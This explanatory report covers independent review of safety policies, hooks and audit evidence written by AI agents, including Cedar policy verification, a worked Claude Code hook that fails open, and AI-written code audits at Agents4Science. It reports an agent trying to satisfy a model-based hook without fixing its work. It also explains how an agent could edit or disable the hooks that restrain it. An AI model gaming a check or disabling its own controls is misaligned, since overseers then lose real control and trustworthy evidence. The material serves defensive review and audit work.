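# Independent Review of Safety Policies, Hooks and Audit Evidence Produced by AI Agents

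## What a critic checks, and what makes it independent

In an independent review, someone who did not produce a piece of work examines it before others rely on it. Accountants and safety engineers have organised such reviews for decades, and until recently people wrote all the work being reviewed. Companies now also use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can read files, run commands and work on a task over many steps. These agents draft safety policies, write the code that enforces them, and assemble the records that auditors later see.

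Policies, enforcement code and audit records are safety artifacts, meaning documents or code that are supposed to make a system safe or show that it is. The critic, either a person or a second AI agent, looks for faults in the artifact but does not write or approve it. The best-documented reviews are of artifacts that people wrote at least partly, and reviews of work written entirely by agents are scarcer.

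### Policies, hooks and audit evidence

A policy is a written or machine-readable rule on what a system may do. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service that checks every request an agent makes to an outside tool against a set of rules before letting it through. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation. Developers who don't write Cedar can describe a rule in English, and the service generates candidate policies from the description. It then uses automated reasoning to find policies that are too permissive, too restrictive, or impossible to satisfy. In one AWS example, the English description allows a user called "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. The documentation tells developers to verify that the generated policy matches the requirement. This check needs someone who knows the requirement, because automated reasoning can establish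 that a rule is coherent but not whether the company meant $500 per refund or per customer.

A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point in an agent's work and can stop an action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can be a shell command, a call to a web service, or a prompt to a language model. Anthropic explains that written instructions to the agent are only advisory, whereas a hook runs every time. Claude can also write hooks, so the agent that a hook restrains may be its author. For example, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write a hook that blocks writes to a project's migrations folder, then gives steps for confirming that the new hook is in place and for triggering it once.

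Audit evidence consists of the logs, test results, screenshots, minutes and other records that a company offers to show that a control exists and works. For financial audits, the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines it more broadly in its standard *AS 1105* as all the information an auditor uses to reach conclusions, including information that contradicts what management asserts. Agents produce such records as they work. Anthropic advises users to have Claude show the test output, the command with its result, or a screenshot instead of asserting success. Auditors expect to use agents as well. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), reports that participants foresee AI systems that first work alongside auditors and eventually run whole audit processes,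 and that they regard human oversight as non-negotiable.

### Claim, evidence and the step between them

Suppose an agent drafts a data policy that claims "all deletions are logged and reviewed weekly". The critic asks which log, who reviewed it, and when. As evidence, the agent has attached a screenshot of a settings page with logging switched on and a recurring calendar entry titled "log review". Nobody wrote down the inference connecting this evidence to the claim, which is that because logging is on and the meeting is in the calendar, every deletion leaves an entry and somebody reads the entries each week.

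Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt any of these parts a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim might be false, such as a deleted customer record with no matching log entry. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the screenshot coming from a test server. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference even if the evidence is sound. For example, the log might record deletions made through the web interface but miss those an engineer makes directly in the database. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* gives the more general example of inferring from successful tests that a system works, which fails if the tests missed important conditions.

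The terminology varies. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) has only two categories and treats inadequate evidence as a form of undercutting. It also compares searching for defeaters to searching for hazards in a dangerous machine, where engineers do not wait for a hazard to appear. Searching deliberately is useful because people who set out only to prove a claim tend to collect support for it. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of where this confirmation bias can lead.

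A small gap can also have wide effects, because when one claim is unsupported, so is every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the argument, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out. If nobody reads the deletion log, for example, the company cannot claim that it would notice an improper deletion within a week, or give any broader assurance about customer data that depends on noticing. Critics should therefore record why they raised a doubt and, if they later drop it, why they dropped it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends such a record especially for dismissed doubts, so that a later reviewer can audit the dismissal.

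In practice a critic of safety artifacts looks for three faults: unsupported claims, inconsistencies and missing checks.

A claim is unsupported when the cited evidence is absent, invented, or does not show what the author claims. The claim that cites the calendar entry is unsupported because the entry shows only that somebody planned a meeting. Even a signed form from each meeting would add little, because a signature on a review is "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works, according to the American audit profession's Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019). Auditors want to see which differences the reviewer noticed, how they investigated them and what they concluded.

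Inconsistency means that two parts of the artifact contradict each other, or that the artifact contradicts the system it describes. Suppose another page of the data policy has the system erase its logs after five days. A weekly reviewer, however diligent, would then miss two days of logs every week. The PCAOB requires an auditor who finds two conflicting records to do whatever further work resolves the conflict, rather than choose the more convenient record, and then to consider what the conflict means for the rest of the audit.

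A missing check is a test or control that the claim requires but nobody carried out. For example, the deletion policy says "all", so somebody has to delete a record by every available route and look for the entry each time. This fault is the hardest to see because the text itself contains no error. The critic has to work out from the claim which checks should exist and then notice that one is missing.

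### Author, critic and decider

The critic's findings are of little use unless someone has the authority to act on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The same division of roles works for simpler artifacts. For example, an agent drafts a deletion policy, a critic reports that nobody tested direct database deletions, and the head of security decides whether to delay the policy or approve it despite the gap.

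The same body sometimes both reviews and approves, as Buhl and colleagues note of regulators. This can work, but an outsider who later discovers a fault cannot easily tell whether the reviewer missed it or found it and judged it tolerable.

A critic can also easily become an author by rewriting a faulty paragraph, and the new paragraph then needs a different critic. Anthropic's recommended procedure for Claude Code keeps the roles separate. The reviewing agent returns its findings to the session that wrote the code, which makes the corrections and can request another review. But unless a person reads the findings, the authoring agent also decides which ones to act on.

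CCAB, a group of accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland, says in its consultation draft, *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), that accountants may delegate tasks to an AI agent but remain responsible for the outcome. Being responsible does not guarantee that they will review the agent's work carefully, however. Anthropic says of its own permission prompts that by about the tenth approval, users click through without reviewing anything.

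### The self-review threat

The objection to authors checking their own work is much older than AI agents. Its best-known formulation is in the code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to, by IESBA's own count. Paragraph 120.6 A3 lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's compliance with the profession's principles. One is the self-review threat, which is that the accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment", or of an earlier activity, that they will rely on in their current work. The definition also covers earlier work by "another individual within the accountant's firm or employing organization".

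The threat arises from the circumstances, even when the accountant is honest. The accountant has to consider whether a reasonable and informed third party would think the threat acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard such as an additional reviewer, or give up the work. The code also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor with sound judgment can still lack independence in appearance, which gives readers good reason to discount the audit.

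The code is about people, so applying it to AI models is an analogy, but a useful one. An agent that reviews a hook it has just written is like the accountant who relies on an earlier judgment, and a second copy of the same model is much like a colleague from the same firm. CCAB gives an example that involves AI directly, in which an accountant uses a system they helped design or implement, with no independent oversight.

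For example, when CCAB drafted its own statement, its Ethics Group gave several AI tools a template, links to professional guidance and an initial draft that the group had produced. The drafters combined parts of the outputs, and members of the Ethics Group refined and checked the result, so the group was partly checking text based on its own draft. Technical specialists in CCAB's member bodies also checked the draft, and the profession at large could comment on it. Two typos still reached the published version, "took" for "tool" and "beach" for "breach". Neither alters a rule, but someone reading the text for the first time would probably have caught both.

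### Four kinds of independence

A critic can be independent in its incentives, information, origin or method, and being independent in one of these ways does not make it independent in the others.

Incentives are the most familiar concern. The IESBA code calls this the self-interest threat, in which a financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) applies the same concern to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit roles, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on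 the companies they audit. A language model draws no fee, but incentives can still affect its review, because the person who runs it may have a deadline to meet, and that person writes the model's instructions and can discard its findings.

Independence of information means that the critic has not seen the author's reasoning. When an agent checks its own change, its context (the text the model is processing) still contains every earlier argument for making the change. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast this with review in a fresh context, where the reviewer starts from the changed code instead of the builder's account of it. According to the slides, a reviewer with a fresh context is no smarter, but it has no earlier approval to defend. Claude Code's reviewing agent likewise receives only the changes and the criteria for judging them.

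An independent critic should work without the author's account of why everything is fine, but still needs the underlying records, and generally the more of them the better. A critic who has never seen the deletion log, for example, cannot say whether it is complete. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for audits, on which a higher level requires both deeper access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements.

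Independence of origin requires a critic from a different organisation or, for a machine, a different model. A fresh session of the same model starts without the author's reasoning but has the same training. If a gap in that training led the author to overlook that engineers can delete records directly in a database, the second session will probably overlook it too. Researchers have also tested whether models rate their own output too highly. The IESBA definition covers a similar problem among people by including colleagues' work. A different company name is weak evidence of different origin, because two firms may use the same underlying model or template.

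A critic is independent in method when it reruns or measures something that the author only described. Auditors call the strongest version reperformance, which the PCAOB defines as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company staff originally performed. In the deletion example, the critic deletes a test record and looks for the entry. For a hook, the critic attempts the forbidden action and sees whether the hook blocks it. The PCAOB treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and does not accept company staff's answers alone as sufficient support for concluding that a control works. Anthropic instead advises reading the evidence that Claude supplies, because this is faster than running the verification again. That is reasonable for a routine code change, but not when the agent that wrote the control also assembled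 the evidence, because the critic then has only that agent's work to go on. A critic also cannot count on recognizing a false record by reading it. The PCAOB's standard does not require even professional auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, though they must do more work when something suggests that a document is not genuine.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a critic performs. Recall is the share of the real faults that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real faults. A critic that objected to every sentence of the deletion policy would have perfect recall but very low precision. If it instead raised only one objection, and that objection was well founded, its precision would be perfect even though it might have missed nearly all the faults.

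Anthropic warns that a machine critic told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that an author who acts on all of them ends up with needless code and tests for situations that cannot occur. It recommends having the critic report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. This should reduce false alarms, but the critic will probably miss more real problems, since a missing check is often one that nobody thought to state as a requirement.

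Precision is also easier to measure than recall, because someone can check whether each finding is correct. Measuring recall requires a full list of the real faults. Researchers can get one by planting errors in a document or having experts compile the list beforehand, but nobody has one in an ordinary review. When a critic returns no findings on the deletion policy, the head of security cannot tell from the report whether the policy is sound or the critic has poor recall.

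## Access policies and hooks written by coding agents

A hook or a machine-readable access policy is code, so a critic can run it and see what it blocks, whereas a written policy can only be read. Running the code helps because faulty code of this kind often looks correct when read. Whether it protects anything depends on how the surrounding system interprets it, and the agent that wrote it may have misunderstood that system.

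### From a sentence to an access policy

AWS's policy service runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every tool call by default, and each policy allows calls for particular users, tools and conditions, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains. AWS treats the language model as untrusted. An attacker can change what the agent attempts by planting an instruction in something it reads, but the instruction does not change the gateway's rules.

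An administrator writes a sentence, such as one that lets "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500, and a language model translates it into Cedar. Every Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names the user, action and resource, and optional conditions. In this example, the rule permits the refund action if the username on the login is "refund-agent" and the amount in the tool call is below 500. The service then uses the tools' descriptions to build a schema of the existing tools and parameters, and rejects any rule that refers to anything else. It checks the remaining rules with automated reasoning and returns any errors to the model for correction.

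Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit rule matches it, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit. Vague sentences translate badly, and AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable". Precise sentences can still leave gaps. For example, the refund rule checks each call separately, so it would allow ten refunds of $499 in a row. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) notes that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. However, AWS also offers a language called Dogwood for policies that depend on what happened earlier in the session.

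The critic should also check whether enforcement is switched on. AWS provides a log-only mode for testing that records each decision without acting on it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a denial in the log means the system blocked the action.

### From a proposed action to a blocked one

A hook works at a different point, inside the program that runs the agent. In Claude Code, the PreToolUse event occurs just before Claude uses a tool. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a name or pattern in a settings file. An optional condition can narrow the match, for instance to shell commands that begin with "rm", the Unix command for deleting files. If everything matches, Claude Code starts the hook's program and passes it a structured description of the proposed action, including the exact command.

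The program can answer by printing a decision or through its exit status, the number that every program returns when it ends. Anthropic documents what each answer does. For a PreToolUse hook that runs a shell command on macOS or Linux, the main cases are these:

| What the hook's program does | Result by default | Result with `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with status 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
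| Ends with status 0 and prints a "deny" decision | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Ends with status 0 and prints nothing | The call goes on to the normal permission checks | The call goes on to the normal permission checks |
| Ends with status 1 and prints no decision | The call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Cannot start, for example because its path is wrong | The call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call |
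| Runs out of time | The call goes on to the normal permission checks | Claude Code blocks the call |

The fourth row is easy to get wrong. Unix programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a programmer who wants a hook to refuse an operation will naturally return 1 too. Anthropic explicitly warns about this, but The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Hooks*, a troubleshooting guide, says that any status other than 0 blocks the operation. A critic who relied on that guide instead of the official reference would approve a hook that returns 1 and blocks nothing.

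When a hook uses a language model to make its decision, an agent may try to satisfy the model without fixing the work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 records an agent doing this.

### A hook that "blocks deletion of production data"

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to protect the company's live database. The agent registers a PreToolUse hook for Bash, the tool through which Claude runs shell commands, and writes this script:

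```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Blocks deletion of production data
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if grep -qi 'prod' <<< "$command" &&
   grep -qiE 'drop|delete|rm ' <<< "$command"; then
  echo "Blocked: this would delete production data" >&2
  exit 1
fi
exit 0
```

The script extracts the proposed command with the utility jq. If the command contains both "prod" and a word for deletion, the script prints a message and exits with status 1. Otherwise it exits with status 0.

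The agent also writes two tests, and both pass. The first gives the script a command that drops the customer table in the production database, and it passes if the script prints the message and returns anything other than 0. The second gives the script a harmless command that lists files, and it passes if the script returns 0. A reviewer who reads the description, the script and the test results sees a hook that recognises a dangerous command, prints "Blocked" and has a passing test for that case.

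Claude then proposes the same command in a real session. The script recognises it, prints the message and returns 1. Claude Code treats this as an error in the hook and lets the command go ahead, so the hook has failed open. Unless something else stops the command, it deletes the customer table. The session transcript shows an error notice with the first line of the script's message, which begins with "Blocked". If the company later searches its transcripts for that word to show an auditor that the control works, it will count this deletion as a success.

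The tests missed the fault because they ran the script without Claude Code, which decides whether to block an action. Their author wrote both the script and the test on the mistaken assumption that any exit status other than 0 means refusal. A reviewer can find the mistake in a minute by looking up status 1 in the official reference.

Changing the 1 to a 2 repairs that fault but not the others. The hook runs only for Bash, so Claude Code doesn't start the script if Claude reaches the database through a separate query tool. Such tools usually come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through a common protocol, and the matcher has to follow their naming scheme. For a server called "db", the matcher has to be `mcp__db__.*`. The shorter `mcp__db` matches no tool, because Claude Code compares it with each tool's full name. If a plugin supplies the server, the tool names also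 include the plugin's name, and `mcp__db__.*` doesn't match them either. Even with the correct matcher, this script could still let the deletion through, because it looks for a field called "command", and a database tool may well put its query in a field with another name.

The script also misses some deletions that go through Bash. Claude might run a maintenance program called `cleanup.py` that empties the production tables, and the command would contain neither "prod" nor "delete". No list of forbidden words can cover every such case. Anthropic describes the hook's optional filter on commands as best-effort and recommends the separate permission system for anything that needs a hard refusal. For this risk, a database login without permission to delete would be safer than either.

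The critic then asks what happens when the hook breaks. The command goes ahead if someone moves the script so that Claude Code cannot start it, if the script crashes with any status other than 2, or if it hangs until its time limit. Setting `onFailure` to "block", which requires version 2.1.295 or later, blocks the command in all three cases. But it does not help if jq is missing from the machine. The script as written then carries on with an empty command, finds no forbidden words and returns 0, which Claude Code treats as success. The script itself has to check that it received a command and return 2 if it did not.

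Where the hook is stored matters too, because the agent it restrains may be able to edit it. Claude Code normally picks up changes to its settings files automatically, so an agent that can write to the project's settings can remove the hook or disable all of the project's hooks. A hook in settings managed centrally by an administrator stays active regardless of the project's settings.

All this makes it hard to trust a hook that nobody has seen block anything. For a hook that protects certain files, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to add a comment to a protected file and confirming that Claude Code blocks the edit. The equivalent here is to set up a disposable database with "prod" in its name, ask Claude to delete a table by each available route, and check afterwards that the table still exists, which is better evidence than a message saying the deletion was blocked. The critic should also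 remove the script temporarily and ask for a harmless command, which Claude Code ought to block if `onFailure` is set correctly. The same command should then run once the script is restored, because a hook that blocks everything would also pass the earlier tests.

Even when a hook successfully refuses a call, that result applies only to the machine where it happened. On Windows without Git Bash, a Windows version of the Bash shell, a failing hook can block the call even if `onFailure` is not set. Once somebody installs Git for Windows, the same hook no longer blocks the call.

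### Rules that cancel each other or never apply

Running a policy on sample requests tests only those requests, but a policy for an online shop has to handle every combination of customer, product and amount. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits refunds of up to $1,000 if the customer's tier is Gold "and" Platinum, where the author meant "or". Since a customer has only one tier, the rule never permits a refund.

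In a second AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permit has no effect because a forbid overrides a permit and every refund under $100 is also under $500, even though each rule looks reasonable by itself.

An SMT solver finds both faults without trying any sample requests. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and the solver is a program that takes a logical formula, which may include numbers and text, and either finds values that make it true or proves that no such values exist. For the first rule, the formula is

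tier = Gold and tier = Platinum and amount ≤ 1000.

No request satisfies it, so the rule is dead. For the pair of rules, the solver looks for a request that matches the permit but not the forbid:

(tier = Gold and amount < 100) and not (tier is Gold or Platinum, and amount < 500).

Once the tier is Gold, the second half requires an amount of at least 500 and the first half requires one below 100, so again no request qualifies. If the forbid rule instead covered only refunds below $50, the solver would return an example such as a Gold customer with a refund of $75. The solver's proof covers every possible amount, whereas a tester who tried a thousand amounts could only suspect that the permit never works. Such a proof is possible because Cedar leaves out loops and other features that make ordinary programs hard to analyse.

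The solver cannot determine which of the two rules is wrong. The company may have wanted to allow small refunds and forbid large ones, and somebody typed "less than" instead of "more than". Or it may have suspended small refunds after a fraud and forgotten to delete the old rule permitting them. Both histories produce the same formulas, so the only way to find out which one happened is to ask someone who knows.

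A solver can compare a policy with an intention only if somebody first writes the intention down as another formula. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, describe a system that does this before it writes the policy. From the plain-language requirements it derives floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what the policy may allow. If P is the set of requests that the policy allows, then within each scope the solver has to show that

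floor ⊆ P ⊆ ceiling.

If the solver cannot do this, it usually returns a counterexample, a specific request that falls outside one of these limits. The researchers' running example is a music app in which band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When they deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver returned a request to download an embargoed track from a producer who was not a band member.

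In AutoCedar, a language model proposes the pieces of the floors and ceilings, and a person or another model approves them. If the first model reads "band member" as a job title instead of membership of the band that made the album, members of any band could download the tracks. The policy would still satisfy every floor and ceiling, because those would rest on the same misreading. Vatsa and colleagues concede that no later check can detect this, so the reviewer has to catch it at the start.

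### How often generated policies are correct

Current models rarely make the errors that a syntax checker catches. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave two leading models 375 plain-language requirements, each with a schema, and allowed one attempt per requirement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in every case. But only 33.6% of Astra's policies and 30.7% of Opus 5's passed every check of what the policy should allow and deny.

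One requirement from their data shows how a valid policy can be wrong. A company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A natural way to write the network exception is as a separate permit rule. That rule has no time restriction, so it also lets managers on the corporate network make payments at midnight. To notice the fault, a reader would have to work out how the two rules combine.

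However, the one-third figure depends on checks that AutoCedar also generated. Zhou and colleagues assessed whether these checks match the requirements only by having people and language models review a sample. When a requirement is ambiguous, a policy that follows a different but sensible reading counts as wrong.

Vatsa and colleagues used a firmer standard in their own test of 200 requirements. They wrote each rule as a structured specification, used an ordinary program to compile the specification into a reference policy, and had a language model turn the specification into prose. A generated policy counted as correct only if a solver proved that it allows exactly the same requests as the reference. GPT-6-Luna, working directly from the prose and a given schema, got 132 of the 200 right, or 66%. The researchers acknowledge that prose produced from a specification is more explicit than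 most real requirements, so this figure may overstate how well the model would do in practice. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers in which models without step-by-step reasoning matched the reference policy 45.8% of the time and reasoning models 93.7%. These results differ so widely that the difficulty of the requirements and the grading method seem to matter at least as much as the model, and none of the percentages is a general error rate for policies written by agents.

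With AutoCedar's breakdown of the requirements and its solver, the same GPT-6-Luna got 178 of the 200 right. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 produced wrong policies that passed all their own checks, because the checks themselves were wrong. In 16 cases the floor required access that the reference policy denies, in two the ceiling ruled out access that the reference allows, and in one both were wrong. About one in ten of the 197 policies the solver certified was therefore wrong, usually because it allowed too much access.

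The gap was wider on three sets of real requirements, from healthcare, education and conference management, where each method also had to write its own schema. The researchers turned the requirements into 316 specific requests. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of these, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 correctly. Its healthcare schema defined resources and actions too broadly to tell some cases apart. The researchers translated the requests into each schema by hand, which leaves some room for judgement.

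Much of a solver's value seems to come from the detail in its feedback. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to write Cedar policies and let it revise them. Telling the model only that a policy had failed raised its success rate by 2 percentage points. Describing each failed check, with a counterexample where the solver had one, raised the rate from 42.9% to 64%. But the same checks supplied the feedback and graded the result, so the gain measures how well the model repairs faults it is told about, and any fault that no check covers would have remained after every revision.

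In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude translate 372 access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. A single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the rules. A pipeline that split each rule into parts, checked the parts against a schema and returned errors to the model reached 50.3%. Most of the difference is due to missing output, since the single prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules. On those 77, the single prompt got 74% right and the pipeline 90.9%, which better measures what the extra steps contributed.

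"Correct" here means that the policy compiled, passed a style checker, and passed two tests, one with a request it should allow and one with a request it should deny. The pipeline also adjusts these tests to fit the policy. It reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing values to the first request so that the rule allows it. If the second request satisfies the rule, the pipeline changes the request until the rule denies it. For example, if the model wrongly requires a nurse to have a manager's approval before reading a chart, the pipeline adds the approval to the test request and the test passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list tests by a separate model or a person as future work.

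The paper's most useful finding for a critic is that the single prompt often failed to write working prohibitions. Eight of the 77 rules were supposed to forbid something, and it produced a working prohibition for three of them. For the others, it often wrote only a default that denies whatever nothing else allows. Such a policy compiles and refuses requests when tested alone, but it no longer prevents the forbidden action once somebody adds a broader permission. The pipeline got seven of the eight right, but the paper's text says its safeguards reduced such failures to zero, which is a small inconsistency with the table of results.

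Mondl and colleagues used a second model as a critic, alongside Cedar's own checking tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated an 88-rule safety policy for an agent that works with medical records into Cedar, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether the result matched the original text. The researchers then replayed recorded sessions of the agent through the finished rules. They report how much the rules blocked but not how many were correct. They also did not compare policies written with and without the second model, so its contribution is unknown.

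Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rate of blocking as a sign that the generated rules cover more of the policy than earlier rules written by people, which addressed 23 of the 88. They may be right, but the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 sessions in which the agent tried to write to a record during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before it writes anything, and in a recorded benchmark session there may have been nobody to confirm. Whatever the cause, a single rule that forbade all writing would have scored slightly higher. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers respond to overly strict policies by switching the protection off.

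## Code audits of AI-written papers at the Agents4Science conference

Like a safety report, a research paper makes claims in prose and offers code and results as evidence. In 2025, the Agents4Science conference published papers written by AI agents, along with audits of the papers' code that were also written by AI agents. Most of the papers are unrelated to safety, but the one examined most closely below describes a system for supervising other AI agents.

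### How the conference worked

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science, where AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. Submissions closed on 15 September 2025, decisions followed on 5 October, and the conference took place online on 22 October, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). People could offer ideas and check outputs, but under the rules in Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities* the agent was supposed to write the code and text and make the figures.

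*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each score the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

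All three models received the same instructions, but GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's averaged 4.23. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

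The code audits are separate from these reviews, and Bianchi and colleagues do not mention them. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) describes each one as "an agentic audit on the submitted codebase", so an AI agent produced it. Three of the five audits discussed here list Claude Code as the auditor, and the other two list no auditor. The five share most of their headings, which suggests the organisers gave the agent a common set of instructions.

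The organisers do not mention any human check of the audits, and there is little sign of one. Three of the five audits are dated 2024, a year before the conference. One of these, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157, is dated 15 October 2024 but discusses code changes from July and August 2025. A careful reader would probably have corrected this inconsistency.

The audits also seem to have come too late to affect which papers the conference accepted. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 is dated 14 October 2025, nine days after the decisions. It advises reviewers to obtain the full experimental results before deciding, but the conference had already accepted the paper and had no revision stage. Agents4Science's *Conference Recording* (2025) lists submission 284 among the three outstanding papers. The conference also accepted submissions 157,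 197 and 213, and probably 325, since one accepted title closely matches its subject.

### Submission 325 and its mock verifiers

To audit a paper against its code, a critic lists the paper's claims and finds the code that should produce each one. The critic then checks whether that code does what the paper describes or only uses the same name for something else. For a numerical result, the critic also needs the output file or, better, a fresh run.

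Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* (2024) on submission 325, another of the misdated audits, shows why the question about the real thing matters. The submission presents "Hierarchical Delegated Oversight", a system that checks the behaviour of other AI agents. It is meant to break a difficult question into smaller ones, arrange them in a tree, and delegate them to verifiers, which are components that each check a particular kind of claim. For a question q, a routing rule picks the verifier V with the greatest expected gain Δu per unit of cost c:

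V* = argmax_V Δu(q; V) / c(V, q).

The auditor counted 4,842 lines of code in nine main modules and found nearly everything the paper describes, including the tree, the routing formula and four defences against colluding verifiers. The code handled errors properly, had no empty placeholder functions in critical places, and came with a test script that passed. A reviewer who only compared the list of components with the paper would have approved the code.

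The problem was in the verifiers. One is named after natural language inference, a technique in which a trained model judges whether one text supports another, but the submitted code contains no such model. It gives a claim a starting score of 0.7 if the text contains "true", "correct" or "valid", and 0.3 otherwise, then adds a random number between −0.2 and 0.2. The statement "the answer is correct" therefore scores between 0.5 and 0.9 whatever the answer was, and so does "the answer is incorrect", because the code looks for the letters "correct" anywhere in the text.

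Programmers call a stand-in like this a mock. Mocks are a normal part of testing, since they let a developer check that the rest of a program works without paying for a real model. But they cannot show how well the finished system would detect misbehaviour, which is what the paper reports. The auditor's comparison came out as follows:

| Claim in the paper | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Oversight is 95% accurate | 76.7% in the demonstration |
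| Cost efficiency improves 3 to 5 times | 0.0 times, with every cost recorded as zero |
| Token efficiency doubles | 1.0 times, so no improvement |
| Hallucinations fall by 28% | They fall by 100% |
| Delegation goes two or three levels deep | No delegation in any recorded episode |
| The system was tested on WebArena and AgentBench, two benchmarks for AI agents | No benchmark data, and no code connecting the system to either benchmark |

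The lack of delegation is the most damaging result because delegation is the paper's main idea. The auditor suggests that the routing code may be faulty, or that the system accepts the mocks' output so readily that it never generates a further question. The perfect score on hallucinations is also a problem, and the auditor rightly treats it as a sign that the metric was not measuring hallucinations.

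In the recorded decisions, the system correctly rejected all four cases of misaligned behaviour but wrongly rejected both acceptable ones, so a program that rejected everything would have been just as accurate. The system's accuracy on these six cases was 67%, not 76.7%. The two figures may come from different runs, but the auditor did not explain the difference.

The comparisons with other methods have a similar weakness. The evaluation code hardcodes an accuracy of 0.72 for a single verifier and a token cost of 2.0 for human supervision. It measures neither method, so any advantage over them would depend on these fixed values. The auditor noticed this too, but still praised the submission for having no hardcoded results.

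The submission was open about the mocks in places. The README file that introduces the code explains that they limit the performance figures, and another file gives the accuracy as 76.7%, but the paper reports 95%. The auditor counted these admissions in the submission's favour and gave a verdict of MEDIUM, partly because the code was complete and could run. That grade is reasonable for a software prototype but too lenient for a paper whose performance figures the auditor itself called "essentially meaningless".

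Other critics can look for the same signs. According to comments in the code, it "would use actual NLI model" in practice, and the required software included no library for running one. A check that costs nothing is also suspicious when the real version would have to call a model. The surest test, as with a hook, is to try the component on a case with a known answer. For this verifier, a statement and its opposite would be enough.

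### How far to trust the audits

Submissions 325 and 197 received a grade of MEDIUM, 157 received MEDIUM-HIGH, and 213 and 284 received HIGH. Five audits from a conference that reviewed 253 papers cannot show how often the code failed to support the claims. The grades are also hard to compare. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 lists one critical problem and two of high severity, yet 197 received the same grade as 325. The formulas in 197 matched the paper but the experimental results were missing, whereas the available results in 325 contradicted the paper.

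The auditor's best finding was in submission 213, which trains a neural network to choose between investments in office buildings. The trained network has three layers, but the evaluation code applies only the last. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* concludes that the published results may not reflect what the network learned. The problem is probably worse, because the last layer takes 64 numbers as input and, by the auditor's own count, the code supplies 14. The calculation should therefore stop with an error instead of giving a wrong answer, which the auditor could have confirmed by trying to run the code. Although the submission contained no trained network and none of the main result files, the auditor still judged that the core research was "likely valid".

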